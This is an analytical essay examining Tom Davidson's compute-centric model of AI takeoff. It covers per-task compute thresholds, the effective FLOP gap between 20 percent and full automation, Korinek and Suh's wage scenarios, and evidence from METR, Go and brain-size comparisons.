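Davidson's result of 1 billion AGIs is at the favourable end of the second row. For most language tasks, the measurements support a saving of about one OOM, the bottom of his range. Villalobos and Atkinson found savings of three to four OOMs only in coding problems and formal mathematical proofs, where a computer can check the answer. They tested models much smaller than the one in Davidson's example, so the rates could differ at that scale.

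Large savings in training compute also use up most of the runtime compute, which limits how many AGIs can run. A few thousand AGIs, or even 100,000, could not replace the world's workers, but they could be enough to replace the tens of thousands of people developing software for advanced AI. Developers could therefore use this trade to automate parts of their own research, especially programming, well before they could automate the same share of work across the economy.

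Companies that serve many customers have a reason to do the opposite and spend more on training so that each answer costs less. Villalobos and Atkinson calculated that two OOMs of extra training compute could reduce the compute needed for each inference by one OOM. They expected the models that companies offered to the public to be cheap to run, and more capable versions that used more runtime compute to be available only on a small scale. They suggested that AI companies might use the more capable versions to speed up their own research.

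### Reasoning models

Reasoning models rely on chain of thought, and Villalobos and Atkinson could not estimate how much training compute that technique saved. Their 2023 rates cannot be used to estimate how far reasoning models extend the trade between runtime and training compute. The rates describe what happens when a developer gives an existing model more time, but a reasoning model has also been trained to use that time. Part of its improvement over an older model comes from better training methods and part from extra runtime compute. Davidson's framework counts the training methods as software progress and the extra thinking as part of the trade. A forecaster who counts the whole improvement under both will expect full automation too early.

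Reinforcement learning is best suited to tasks whose answers a computer can check. Repeated sampling had already saved the most training compute on those tasks, so strong results on them are weak evidence that longer thinking would make up for a smaller training run in work such as negotiation or management.

Longer thinking also makes each answer more expensive. At the prices Davidson used, a system that needed 100 times as much computation as an AGI would cost $10,000 an hour with 2020 algorithms. Chips and algorithms would together have to become 1,000 times as cost-effective to bring this down to $10 an hour. Until then, the system would be profitable only for high-value work.

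## The assumption that each task has its own compute threshold

A requirement of 10³⁶ effective FLOP is only the compute at which AI can do everything. The Full Takeoff Model gives each cognitive task its own threshold to estimate how much AI can do before then. AI can perform a task once the effective compute of the largest training run reaches that task's threshold, and cannot perform it at all below that.

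Let E stand for the effective compute of the largest run, R(T) for the threshold of task T, and w(T) for its weight. The share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform is then

s(E) = Σ w(T), over every task T for which R(T) ≤ E

Suppose an economy has only three tasks. Email has a weight of 25 percent and a threshold of 10³¹ FLOP, scheduling has 15 percent and 10³², and legal argument has 60 percent and 10³⁵. A run of 10³³ FLOP produces AI that can do email and scheduling, so the automated share is 40 percent. It stays there until a run reaches 10³⁵ FLOP, then jumps to 100 percent. With thousands of small tasks, the jumps blend into a smooth curve.

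### How the model fills in the other percentages

Davidson chose the compute levels for 20 percent and 100 percent automation and, as *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* explains, interpolated between them instead of estimating a threshold for each task. The model's code interpolates through a few fixed points, which it places by dividing the requirement for full automation by powers of u = G^(1/7), where G is the effective FLOP gap. With Davidson's best guess of G = 10⁴, u is about 3.7.

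| Share of tasks AI can perform | Rule in the code | Threshold with best-guess settings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | full requirement | 10³⁶ FLOP |
| 50 percent | full requirement ÷ u^4 | 5.2 × 10³³ |
| 20 percent | full requirement ÷ u^7 | 10³² |
| 10 percent | full requirement ÷ u^8.5 | 1.4 × 10³¹ |
| 5 percent | full requirement ÷ u^9.5 | 3.7 × 10³⁰ |
| 0 percent | full requirement ÷ u^10.5 | 10³⁰ |

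Between these points, the share rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The 20 and 50 percent thresholds are 1.71 OOMs apart, and a run of 10³³ FLOP is one OOM above the lower one, so the share there is 20 + 30 × (1 ÷ 1.71), or 37.5 percent. The same method gives 56 percent at 10³⁴ and 78 percent at 10³⁵, so each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly 20 percentage points.

Davidson's evidence for the gap concerns its two ends and is little guide to how the share of tasks AI can automate would grow between them. If most office work depends on the same few abilities, that share might hardly change over two orders of magnitude of compute and then rise steeply.

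The region below 20 percent takes up only two OOMs, and its thresholds also depend on G, so raising the requirement for the hardest tasks while keeping the 20 percent requirement fixed lowers the thresholds for the easiest ones. If a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 10³⁹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶ but still thinks that 20 percent needs 10³², the gap becomes 10⁷ and u becomes 10, so the threshold for 5 percent falls from 3.7 × 10³⁰ to 3.2 × 10²⁹. Wake-up, which Davidson places at 6 percent, then happens about two and a half years earlier, although the forecaster has only changed an opinion about the hardest tasks. Takeoff then lasts about 8.6 years, compared with about 11 if the thresholds below 20 percent stay where they were.

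The spacing also conflicts with Davidson's own expectation that the gap between about 1 percent and 20 percent is at least roughly as large as the gap between 20 and 100 percent. The code makes it 1.9 OOMs instead of four. This gap determines when investors recognize AI's potential and how much early AI helps research.

### Moravec's landscape

Davidson illustrates the rule with a metaphor from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined human abilities as a landscape and the abilities of machines as water rising over it. Arithmetic and chess lie on low ground, and science and art are among the peaks. In Davidson's version, the area of each region is proportional to the weight of its tasks. The height of the ground is the threshold R(T), the water level is the effective compute E, and the share of the land under water is s(E).

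How fast automation spreads depends on how the tasks' compute thresholds are distributed. Where many tasks have similar thresholds, a small proportional increase in training compute automates many of them, and where the thresholds are far apart, the same increase automates few. Davidson's interpolation spreads the thresholds nearly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

### Bounded and long-tailed distributions

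Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use a more general version of the same idea to study growth and wages. They order tasks in "compute space" by how much computation a machine needs to carry them out. An automation index, I, grows exponentially, and machines can do every task below it. The function Φ(I) gives the share of tasks that machines can do, as s(E) does in Davidson's model. But Korinek and Suh's thresholds measure the compute used to carry out a task, while Davidson's measure the compute used in training.

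Korinek and Suh compare two shapes for the distribution of tasks. In the bounded case there is a most complex task, and automation is complete when the index passes it. They justify this case by the finite computing capacity of the human brain. In the unbounded case the distribution has an endless tail, so some tasks always remain for people. The tail could also represent work that society chooses to keep for people, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers.

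The effect on wages depends on how much capital there is. Machines spread over the tasks they can do, while people concentrate on the rest. As automation advances, there is less capital per automated task and more labour per remaining task. Labour stops being scarce when the two amounts are equal, which happens when

Φ(I) = (K ÷ L) ÷ (1 + K ÷ L)

where K is capital and L is labour. With equal amounts of both, this point comes when machines can do half of all tasks, and with ten times as much capital as labour it comes at 91 percent. Beyond it, a worker earns no more than a machine doing the same work. In one example with ten times as much capital, wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks and soon afterwards fall by about 85 percent.

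Over time, saving adds capital and raises wages, while automation eventually reduces them. In the long-tailed case, the outcome depends on how quickly the share of tasks left to people shrinks. With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, their formulas give three ranges:

- If the remaining share shrinks by less than 9 percent a year, wages grow at twice that rate. Their business-as-usual scenario has a rate of 1 percent and wage growth of 2 percent.
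- Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows them down. At 12 percent a year, they grow by 12 percent.
- Above 18 percent, automation outruns saving, and wages fall to what machines earn and stay there.

In the bounded case, wages always collapse. Korinek and Suh simulated full automation in 20 years and in five. In the 20-year scenario, output growth eventually reached 18 percent a year, but wages fell before automation was complete. In the five-year scenario, wages fell after about three years. Another scenario combined a rapid burst of automation with a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapsed at first, then started to recover around the ninth year, once there was enough capital to make labour scarce again.

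A long tail does not always protect wages. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, saving cannot keep up with automation. With a fixed factor that receives 10 percent of output, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario.

Davidson's model belongs to the bounded case. Its curve is close to the one in Korinek and Suh's two full-automation scenarios, where the share of tasks AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Early observations would not easily distinguish this curve from one with a long tail. With a long tail, each tenfold increase in compute might let AI take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks. If that curve matched Davidson's at 20 percent and 37.5 percent, AI could do 51 percent of tasks at 10³⁴ FLOP, compared with 56 percent in Davidson's model. At 10³⁶ FLOP it could do only 70 percent,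 and it would not reach 99 percent until about 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

Later forecasts still link compute to the share of work AI can do. *GATE* (2025) does this for the whole economy, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does it for AI research. METR's median date for passing 99 percent is late 2032, if compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates. That forecast leaves open how difficult the last 1 percent will be, which is where the two distributions differ most.

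### Ranking all tasks by one number

AI's abilities are uneven by human standards. Korinek and Suh note that a computer needs one FLOP for an arithmetic operation that probably takes the human brain the equivalent of billions, while vision, which feels effortless to people, requires a great deal of computation. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* pointed out in 2023 that AI had already passed the best people in some domains but had not reached the weakest in others. This unevenness is a good reason not to judge a task's threshold by how hard people find it. Davidson's rule allows for it by ranking tasks by their difficulty for machines.

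A ranking of tasks by their difficulty for machines is harder to defend when that difficulty depends on how developers train them. The *Takeoff speeds report* lists many reasons why some tasks are easier for AI than others. A task may resemble the text that models learn from, or there may be plenty of demonstrations of it. Memory or constant attention may help with it, or its answers may be easy to check. Developers may also have built a specialised system for it. Most of these advantages have little to do with the size of a training run.

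Suppose the threshold for debugging software is 10³³ FLOP and the threshold for settling customer complaints is 10³² FLOP. Researchers then find a training method that works only on tasks whose results can be checked automatically, and it lowers the debugging threshold to 10³¹ FLOP. The threshold for complaints stays the same. In Moravec's picture, part of the land has sunk. Davidson's model can represent the discovery only as a rise in the water, which would bring AI closer to handling complaints as well.

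The best reply is that a task's threshold is the smallest amount of compute that would be enough with some training method the experts of 2020 could have found. Each task then has a single threshold by definition. Since AGI can be a collection of specialised systems, one training run need not produce every ability. But this definition makes E less informative. A developer who spends the largest budget in the world on a language model does not get a good driving system, even if driving has a lower threshold, because someone still has to collect the driving data and carry out the specialised run.

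If innovations favour different tasks at different times, their effects may average out across the economy, and the share of tasks automated could still rise smoothly. But the order in which tasks are automated would remain unpredictable, which matters because automating AI research early speeds up the automation of the remaining tasks.

The reviewer proposed mapping tasks by how much general intelligence a person needs for them and by how much harder they are for machines than for people. Driving requires little general intelligence, since most adults can learn it, but it has been hard for machines. Automation would spread from tasks that are low on both dimensions towards those that are high on both. A forecaster who looks only at the human dimension will therefore underestimate how far automation has to go. Davidson could still assign each point on this map a total amount of compute, but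 he would have to know how the two kinds of difficulty combine.

### Sharp thresholds and gradual improvement

The rule treats a task as impossible just below its threshold and possible just above it, but measured performance on whole tasks changes more gradually. METR measures how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to a model's success rate against that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In 2025, METR reported that models at the time almost always succeeded at tasks that took people less than four minutes, but less than 10 percent of the time at tasks that took more than about four hours. The curve has since shifted towards much longer tasks.

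The width of that decline roughly shows how gradual a threshold is. From four minutes to four hours is a factor of 60, or about six doublings. METR estimated in 2025 that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, if the curve keeps its shape as it moves, a task of fixed length takes around three and a half years to go from rarely possible to almost always possible. Progress has been faster since 2024, and with a doubling time of four months the transition would take about two years. If effective compute grows by one OOM a year, the transition would span two to three and a half OOMs, a large part of the four OOMs between 20 percent and full automation in Davidson's model.

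Davidson can reply that his tasks are much smaller than METR's. A long task contains many small steps, so AI's success rate could decline gradually with task length even if it has fully mastered some kinds of step and not others. Suppose AI has mastered 99 percent of the kinds of step that occur in software work. A task with 10 randomly chosen steps has a 90 percent chance of including only steps AI has mastered, and a task with 69 steps has a 50 percent chance. The figures are the same if AI can attempt every kind of step but makes a mistake 1 percent of the time. Researchers cannot distinguish the two explanations from an average over many tasks, but they could do so by running the same model on the same task many times. If thresholds are sharp, the model should nearly always pass or nearly always fail, and if errors are random, its results should vary between attempts.

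Whichever explanation is right, METR's results show gradual improvement in the work that employers pay for, though the smallest steps in that work could still have sharp thresholds.

### Doing a task once and doing it reliably

A model that completes a task half the time can do it in some sense, but few employers would let it work alone. Davidson's report contrasts driving, which requires very high reliability, with drafting an email, which does not. He can account for this by setting each threshold at the point where AI is reliable enough for that task. Driving then has a high threshold because even rare mistakes are dangerous, although most of a journey may be easy.

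Small improvements in reliability make a large difference to long tasks. If mistakes are independent and AI gets each step right 97 percent of the time, it has an even chance of completing 23 steps without an error. At 99 percent it has the same chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent almost 700. Models may therefore become useful for long projects quite suddenly as they become more capable.

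How reliable AI needs to be also depends on how easily someone can check its work. Suppose a task takes a person 30 minutes, and AI does it correctly 80 percent of the time. If the person can check the result in five minutes and redo the failures, the average time falls to 5 + 0.2 × 30, or 11 minutes. If checking takes 25 minutes, the average is 31, and the AI saves no time. So two tasks that are equally hard for AI can become profitable to automate at very different levels of ability. Davidson's definition accounts for this by requiring automation to be profitable, but the threshold then depends partly on how a firm organises its work.

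### Tasks that depend on each other

The formula for s(E) adds up tasks as if AI could take over each one separately. In practice, a worker who hands one step to AI has to prepare its inputs and use its outputs. Davidson's example is a presentation, which involves learning about the topic, planning, writing, checking for errors and delivering the talk. AI that can write a presentation from a plan is of limited use if someone must first put the plan into a special format.

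A simple model in a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report* shows how much this could matter. The model has 100 basic subtasks, and each larger task uses 90 of them. AI learns the subtasks one by one in random order, but firms can automate part of a larger task only when AI can do at least 80 of its 90 subtasks. AI has little effect until it has learned about 89 of the 100 subtasks, when it can do 80 of the 90 in a typical larger task. Complete automation comes soon afterwards, although when AI still lacks one subtask, it can do only about one in ten of the larger tasks from start to finish.

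Davidson counts a subtask as one AI can readily perform only if firms have a practical way to hand it over. The share in this example would therefore stay near zero for a long time and then quickly rise to almost 90 percent. He accounts for this by choosing a smaller effective FLOP gap than he otherwise would, since AI that does the first 20 percent of work must already be close to doing the rest.

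The reviewer doubted that a smaller gap could stand in for delays in deployment. Both shorten takeoff, but the path can look quite different. In a simulation where AI speeds up its own improvement without limit, the time between developing a system and using it has to shrink towards zero. If firms always needed six months to rearrange their work, that acceleration would be impossible however small the gap was. The reviewer wanted Davidson either to argue that delays disappear as AI approaches AGI or to model them directly.

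Firms can also get around the difficulty by redesigning the work so that it needs different steps, instead of fitting AI into the existing sequence. Such redesign takes time, which is one reason Davidson's one-year limit matters. With several decades to adapt, firms could benefit from AI that did only a small part of each job, but in Davidson's simulations AI usually crosses the gap in less than 20 years.

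### New tasks

Davidson's list of tasks is fixed, while the economy keeps creating new kinds of work. For example, some people had jobs writing prompts for language models in 2023, work that barely existed in 2020. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs recombine old basic tasks. Writing prompts involves deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before language models.

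This works only if the basic tasks are small enough, and it shifts part of the difficulty to combining them. A teacher has to recall theories, prepare slides and read students' faces while keeping track of the overall plan. If combining old skills in a new way is hard for AI, a job made entirely of familiar parts could still have a high threshold.

Davidson suggests including any new tasks in the requirement for AGI and giving less weight in the production function to tasks that AI has automated. The requirement would then depend on which tasks exist when AGI arrives. If AGI arrives within a few years, the 2020 list of tasks will probably be close enough. If it takes decades, the forecaster has to guess how AI will have changed the economy before running a model meant to predict that change.

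AI could also do new work from the start. The reviewer expected AI to contribute through kinds of thinking that people cannot do, well before it could do everything that people can. Such work has no weight in s(E), so the model may underestimate how much AI adds to output and research before full automation.

He suggested weighting tasks by their value in 2000 or 2010 to test how much the choice of list matters. Machine translation, for example, may look less valuable now because it has become cheap and reliable. If the earlier weights led to a very different forecast, the result would depend a good deal on the choice of 2020.

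## How wide the gap is between 20 percent and full automation

Davidson's best guess for the effective FLOP gap, the ratio between the training requirements for automating 100 and 20 percent of cognitive tasks, is four OOMs, but he considers anything from about one to eight plausible. If full automation requires 10³⁶ FLOP, the 20 percent threshold could therefore be anywhere from 10²⁸ to 10³⁵ FLOP. In his slide presentation *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a gap of one OOM gives a takeoff of about six months if effective compute grows by two OOMs a year, and a gap of eight OOMs gives about 16 years if it grows by half an OOM a year.

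When Davidson made the estimate, AI had not yet reached 20 percent automation, so he had to infer the size of the gap from indirect evidence about language models, games and brains.

### Limits set by existing AI

Davidson was confident that AI like PaLM, which was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, could not do 20 percent of cognitive tasks. If AGI requires 10³⁶ FLOP, the gap between 20 percent and full automation must therefore be less than about 11.5 orders of magnitude, which the *Takeoff speeds report* rounds to 12.

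He lowered this limit by judging how much better AI would have to become to do 20 percent of tasks. After trying OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and looking at research on scaling, he thought a run 300 times larger, at 10²⁷ FLOP, would not be enough. This reduces the maximum gap to nine OOMs. He thought 10²⁸ FLOP would probably also be too little, which would reduce it to eight.

A rough extrapolation of AI's economic value gives a similar answer. Market estimates suggested that this value was doubling about every two years, while the largest training run grew by about one OOM in the same time. Suppose AI in 2022 could have added $500 billion a year to the economy, equivalent to about 1 percent of cognitive work. That value would have to double a little over four times to reach 20 percent. At one OOM per doubling, the 20 percent threshold would be above 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP and the gap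 below 7.5 OOMs. Davidson did not know how reliable the market estimates were. In his summary on Open Philanthropy's website, he writes that the largest training run alone limits the gap to 7.5 OOMs, but this does not follow from the figures beside it. The number probably comes from this extrapolation.

### How much AI improves with scale

GPT-3's training run used about 100 times as much physical compute as GPT-2's, and Davidson assumed its algorithms were about three times as efficient, for a combined increase of 300-fold, or 2.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs). He guessed that once AI could do 20 percent of language-based tasks, two more improvements of this size would let it do all of them, which suggests a gap of five OOMs. Chinchilla scaling gets the same improvement from less compute, so he lowered the estimate to four.

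The guess depends on his impression of how much better GPT-3 was than GPT-2. He acknowledged that people may find it harder to notice differences between systems much less capable than themselves, in which case the step could be larger than it seemed. He loosely checked the guess against scaling papers in which about two OOMs of extra training compute raised scores on large collections of benchmarks by 10 to 40 percent, so crossing the human range would take several OOMs.

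The board game Go allows a more direct comparison with people. Players have Elo ratings, which predict how often one will beat another. About 2,800 points separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world, and each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to DeepMind's AlphaGo. Crossing that range therefore takes four to nine doublings, or roughly one to three OOMs. If the range starts just below professional level, where people begin to earn money from the game, it is 1,400 points wide and takes 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs.

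Davidson gave the Go result more weight than the GPT comparison because it relies less on intuition. But Go is a single game, and AGI requires AI to cross the human range in every kind of cognitive work. He therefore treated four OOMs as a soft lower bound from this evidence and five as a very tentative best guess.

### How much tasks differ from each other

The gap also depends on how much more training the hardest tasks need than the easier ones. The researcher Lukas Finnveden extrapolated GPT models' scores on a set of language benchmarks. If the scores keep rising in a straight line as compute grows exponentially, the models reach 90 percent on the easiest benchmark about four OOMs of compute before the hardest. If the scores follow an S-shaped curve, the difference is about five OOMs.

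The *Takeoff speeds report* adjusts these figures. One of the benchmarks tests text completion, which is almost what the models are trained to do, and leaving it out gives about four OOMs. Chinchilla scaling reduces this to three. Davidson then adds two OOMs because researchers choose benchmarks that are suitably hard for current models, while tasks in the economy vary much more and many do not involve language. The total is about five OOMs, two of which are his guess.

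Some kinds of AI also take much more compute to train than others. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, had 139 million parameters and took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, had 117 million parameters and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Although the models were nearly the same size, AlphaStar used 20,000 times as much compute, or 4.3 OOMs more. DeepMind trained it by reinforcement learning, with many versions playing against each other, and the games gave less frequent and noisier feedback than next-word prediction. If some jobs require systems like AlphaStar and others only language models, this difference alone could make the gap more than four OOMs.

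History also suggests that partial automation can come long before full automation. In a blog post about his draft, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimates that people may have automated over 80 percent of the cognitive tasks done in 1700, when most people worked in agriculture. The machines that did those tasks did not bring people close to automating the rest. AI might likewise do 20 percent of today's tasks with methods that are of little use for the others.

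Davidson concludes from the differences between tasks that the gap is probably more than three orders of magnitude and could be as many as eight. His best guess is five.

### Brain size in people and other animals

Evidence from biology suggests a narrower gap. Davidson's reading of several studies is that a brain 10 percent larger might add about 4.5 IQ points. He assumes that a 10 percent larger AI model gains as much. Making a model ten times larger takes about 24 successive increases of 10 percent, because 1.1²⁴ is about 10. The estimated gain is therefore

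24 × 4.5 ≈ 110 IQ points

This is the difference between an IQ of 45 and an IQ of 155, which he thinks is enough to go from less than 20 percent of tasks to nearly all of them. If training compute grows with the square of model size, a model ten times larger needs 100 times as much, so the gap is two orders of magnitude of training compute.

The gap is smaller under other assumptions. People with larger brains do not get more years of experience to learn from, so a brain ten times larger would use only ten times as much computation over a lifetime. If AI training worked the same way, the gap would be one order of magnitude. Measuring the gap from an IQ of 70 to an IQ of 125 also halves the original estimate to one order of magnitude, and making both changes reduces it to 0.5.

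The calculation extrapolates from small differences between people to a brain ten times the normal size, which nobody has observed. It also assumes that IQ determines which tasks a machine can do. Davidson points out that someone with an IQ of 45 cannot multiply seven-digit numbers mentally, but a calculator can multiply them.

A comparison with chimpanzees gives a similar result. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and Davidson allows another factor of three for better "software". If chimpanzees could not do 20 percent of cognitive tasks even after evolving to do them, a factor of ten in brain computation is enough to cross the gap from 20 percent to full automation. That is one order of magnitude of training compute if training compute grows in proportion to model size, or two if it grows with the square of model size.

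The estimated gap depends heavily on which animal could do 20 percent of the work. Davidson thought it was not crazy to suppose that rats could, if evolution had selected them for it. Rat brains are about 100 times smaller than human brains, which would make the gap four to six orders of magnitude. He found the chimpanzee comparison more plausible.

These comparisons rank brains and AI systems on a single scale of intelligence. But AI may be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so it could reach 20 percent automation while its general abilities were still weak. Davidson therefore raised his estimate based on human brains to between two and three OOMs, and his estimate based on animals to about three. The summary on Open Philanthropy's website gives two OOMs for both.

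### Training horizons and partial automation

Cotra's concept of horizon length suggests a wide gap. The gap would be more than five OOMs if AI could learn the easiest 20 percent of work from ten-second training examples but needed month-long ones for the rest. With one-second and year-long examples, it would be at least 7.5 OOMs. Davidson gave this argument little weight because he was unsure how useful the concept was and whether the two kinds of AI would need very different horizons. He gave it more weight for forecasters who think AGI requires a very large amount of compute.

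Automating only part of a job is difficult, as the example of the 100 subtasks illustrates, which suggests that the gap is narrow. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* adds that firms usually take decades to reorganise work around a new technology. A takeoff of a few years would not give them time to do this.

Davidson cites 2018 research in which Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that machine learning could do some tasks in most occupations but could fully automate few of them, and that firms usually had to redesign jobs to benefit. These findings support his concern about workflows, but they also show that AI's abilities vary a great deal between the tasks in a single job, which suggests a wider gap.

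### How Davidson combined the evidence

The *Takeoff speeds report* gives each line of evidence a weight from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Estimated gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirement for AGI | Upper limit | 5 |
| Abilities of existing AI | Lowers the upper limit | 3 |
| Differences between tasks | More than 3 OOMs, best guess 5 | 4 |
| Improvement with scale within one domain | More than 4 OOMs, best guess 5 | 3 |
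| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 3 OOMs | 3 |
| Animal brain size | 3 OOMs | 2 |
| Horizon length | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Difficulty of partial automation | Narrower | 4 |

Davidson based his overall estimate of four OOMs partly on a weighted average of an adjusted version of this table. Averaging the five rows that give numbers, using 2.5 OOMs for human brains and 5 for horizon length, gives 4.2. The difficulty of partial automation would lower this average somewhat, although Davidson does not say by how much. The estimate is less precise than it looks, because it summarises guesses that range from half an OOM to eight.

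### The reviewer's criticism

The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* rated the evidence for the gap one of the draft's most serious problems. He argued that the gap measures how much harder some tasks are for AI than others, and that improvement within one domain cannot show this. Because AI's abilities are so uneven, the time AI takes to cross the human range in Go is a poor guide to how long it will take to move from Go to management.

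He also thought that the Go comparison could overestimate the gap, if it includes amateurs whom nobody would pay to play, or underestimate it, because it ignores the differences between Go and other work. He wanted the report to explain how each piece of evidence related to the gap, or leave that evidence out.

His other main objection was to averaging the estimates. He regarded the comparisons of brains and benchmarks as lower bounds, because the differences they omit could only widen the gap. If one argument shows that the gap is at least two OOMs and another shows that it is at least four, then it is at least four, and the average of three is too low.

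The objection to averaging is correct for firm lower bounds, but Davidson's are uncertain estimates. The highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high, because choosing it favours estimates that err upward. Davidson had also raised the biological estimates to allow for differences between tasks, so the numbers he averaged were no longer simple lower bounds. In the table, this adjustment is only one or two OOMs, which may be too small.

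The reviewer quotes about four orders of magnitude for the differences between tasks, while the published table gives a best guess of five and a lower bound of more than three. Davidson may have changed the report in response to the review.

The reviewer also defines the gap differently from Davidson. He measures it from the easiest economically useful tasks to the hardest, but Davidson's gap starts after AI can do the easiest 20 percent. On the curve Davidson uses in the Full Takeoff Model, the full range is 1.5 times as wide as the gap, so a gap of four OOMs corresponds to a range of six. The spread of five OOMs between tasks would then mean a gap of only 3.3. The reviewer suggested that the extra compute used by systems like AlphaStar could add to the spread between language tasks, giving a total of more than eight OOMs and so a gap of more than 5.3.

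Whether to add the two spreads depends on how developers train AI for the hardest tasks. They make reasoning models by applying reinforcement learning to a language model that already has broad abilities, so they do not need to train a separate system like AlphaStar for each kind of work. This weakens the case for adding the spreads in full, though it may still hold for tasks with slow or unclear feedback, where each attempt provides little information.

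Removing the evidence about single domains and treating the brain comparisons only as lower bounds leaves the differences between tasks and the horizon argument, which both suggest a gap of about five OOMs. The criticism therefore supports an estimate up to one OOM higher than Davidson's, before any reduction for the difficulty of partial automation. It does more to weaken the case for gaps of one or two OOMs, which relies mainly on the brain comparisons. Davidson says in his blog post that most of the evidence for a small gap ignores AI's comparative advantages.

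Some of the reviewer's comments support a smaller gap. He questioned whether training compute should grow with the square of model size in comparisons between people. Among carnivores and primates, species with more cortical neurons take longer to develop, which suggests that larger brains learn from more experience. He knew of no evidence that this holds within a species, so he thought the two-OOM estimate based on human brains should be halved. Even between species the relationship is loose. Cats take about eight weeks per billion cortical neurons to reach a particular stage in understanding hidden objects, while humans take two weeks per billion to reach the same stage.

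Unless new algorithms overtook the framework, the reviewer thought, takeoff could be slower than Davidson predicted, because the gap might be wider.

### Why a wider gap can bring AGI sooner

A wider gap makes takeoff longer, but in Davidson's model it also makes AGI arrive earlier if the requirement for full automation stays the same. The wider gap then puts the 20 percent threshold at a lower level of compute, so AI starts to speed up research sooner, and the faster research shortens the remaining time to full automation. The reviewer found this counterintuitive and urged Davidson to point it out wherever it came up.

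Suppose AGI requires 10³⁶ FLOP, the largest training run is now 10²⁸ FLOP, and effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year until AI can do 20 percent of tasks. After that, it grows 2.5 times as fast, which matches Davidson's estimate of how much automation shortens the time from 20 percent to full automation.

| | Gap of 2 OOMs | Gap of 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for 20 percent | 10³⁴ FLOP | 10³⁰ FLOP |
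| Years until AI can do 20 percent | 12 | 4 |
| Years from 20 percent to AGI | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Total years until AGI | 13.6 | 8.8 |

With the wider gap, takeoff lasts three times as long, but AGI arrives almost five years earlier. The full model also includes a speed-up before AI reaches 20 percent and an increase in investment at wake-up. Both begin at a lower level of compute when the gap is wider, which brings AGI forward further. Davidson therefore thought that avoiding AGI before 2060 would probably require both a very large training requirement and a narrow gap.

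If the forecaster instead holds the 20 percent threshold fixed, widening the gap makes takeoff longer and AGI later. With that threshold at 10³² FLOP, a gap of two OOMs puts AGI at 10³⁴, and a gap of six puts it at 10³⁸. Someone who learns that the hardest tasks are harder than expected should widen the gap this way, because that isn't evidence about the easiest 20 percent. Someone who learns that AI can do the easy tasks with less compute than expected should lower the 20 percent threshold and leave the requirement for AGI unchanged.

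The result also requires early AI to be useful in research. In the example, if automation brought no speed-up, AGI would take 16 years whatever the gap. If automation made effective compute grow only 1.25 times as fast, the wider gap would bring AGI forward by 1.6 years instead of almost five. The benefit could be this small if automating the easy research tasks barely helped because the remaining tasks limited progress. A wide gap might itself be a sign of such tasks.

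### Why a low requirement means a narrow gap

The gap has to fit between the training compute of AI that cannot yet do 20 percent of tasks and the compute AGI requires. If AGI requires 10³⁰ FLOP and AI trained with 10²⁷ cannot do 20 percent, the gap must be less than three OOMs. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a best guess of two to three OOMs for a requirement of 10³⁰, and five to six if the requirement is 10³⁸ or more. In the second case, the horizon argument and the differences between tasks matter more. Davidson's simulations discard combinations that would imply existing AI was more capable than it really was, which lowers the median gap to 3.3 OOMs.

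The gap can also set a lower bound on the requirement for AGI, as Davidson suggests in his case for a slow takeoff. If automating 20 percent of tasks takes at least 10²⁸ FLOP, and the differences between tasks show a gap of at least five OOMs, then AGI takes at least 10³³ FLOP. A forecaster who expects AGI at 10³⁰ FLOP therefore has to explain why the evidence for a wide gap is wrong, or why AI could do 20 percent of tasks with much less than 10²⁸ FLOP.

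These two ways of reasoning can lead to very different forecasts from the same evidence. Davidson starts from Cotra's biological anchors for the requirement and narrows the gap to fit them. Someone who trusted the comparisons between tasks more than the anchors would keep the gap wide and raise the requirement. Davidson found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years in the model unless AGI required at least 10³⁸ FLOP.

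### What models from 2025 and 2026 add

Later models are most useful for estimating the lower part of the range. If effective compute has grown by about one OOM a year since PaLM in 2022, the largest training runs in 2026 use roughly 3 × 10²⁸ effective FLOP. This estimate could easily be wrong by an OOM or more, mostly because software progress is uncertain. The reviewer noted that coding tools such as Codex and Copilot were already becoming economically useful when he reviewed the draft. Some useful tasks therefore needed no more compute than the largest runs of that time, and AI still could not do all cognitive work about four OOMs later.

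This suggests that the easiest and hardest useful tasks are more than four OOMs apart. On Davidson's curve, the gap from 20 percent to full automation would then be more than 2.7 OOMs, which counts against the narrowest estimates. But with Davidson's best-guess settings, the curve has only about two OOMs between 1 and 20 percent. If the easiest tasks are spread over a wider range of compute than that, automation may have stayed below 20 percent for most of the last four OOMs, and the gap could be two OOMs or less.

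The upper limit on the gap has also become tighter, provided that AGI still requires 10³⁶ FLOP. If AI trained with 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP cannot readily perform 20 percent of tasks, the gap is less than 7.5 OOMs. If it can, either the gap is at least 7.5 OOMs or AGI requires less compute than Davidson thought. A lower requirement would be the more natural explanation, since he considered a gap of eight OOMs to be at the edge of plausibility. If the gap is four OOMs and AI first reaches 20 percent at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, AGI would require about 3 × 10³² FLOP.

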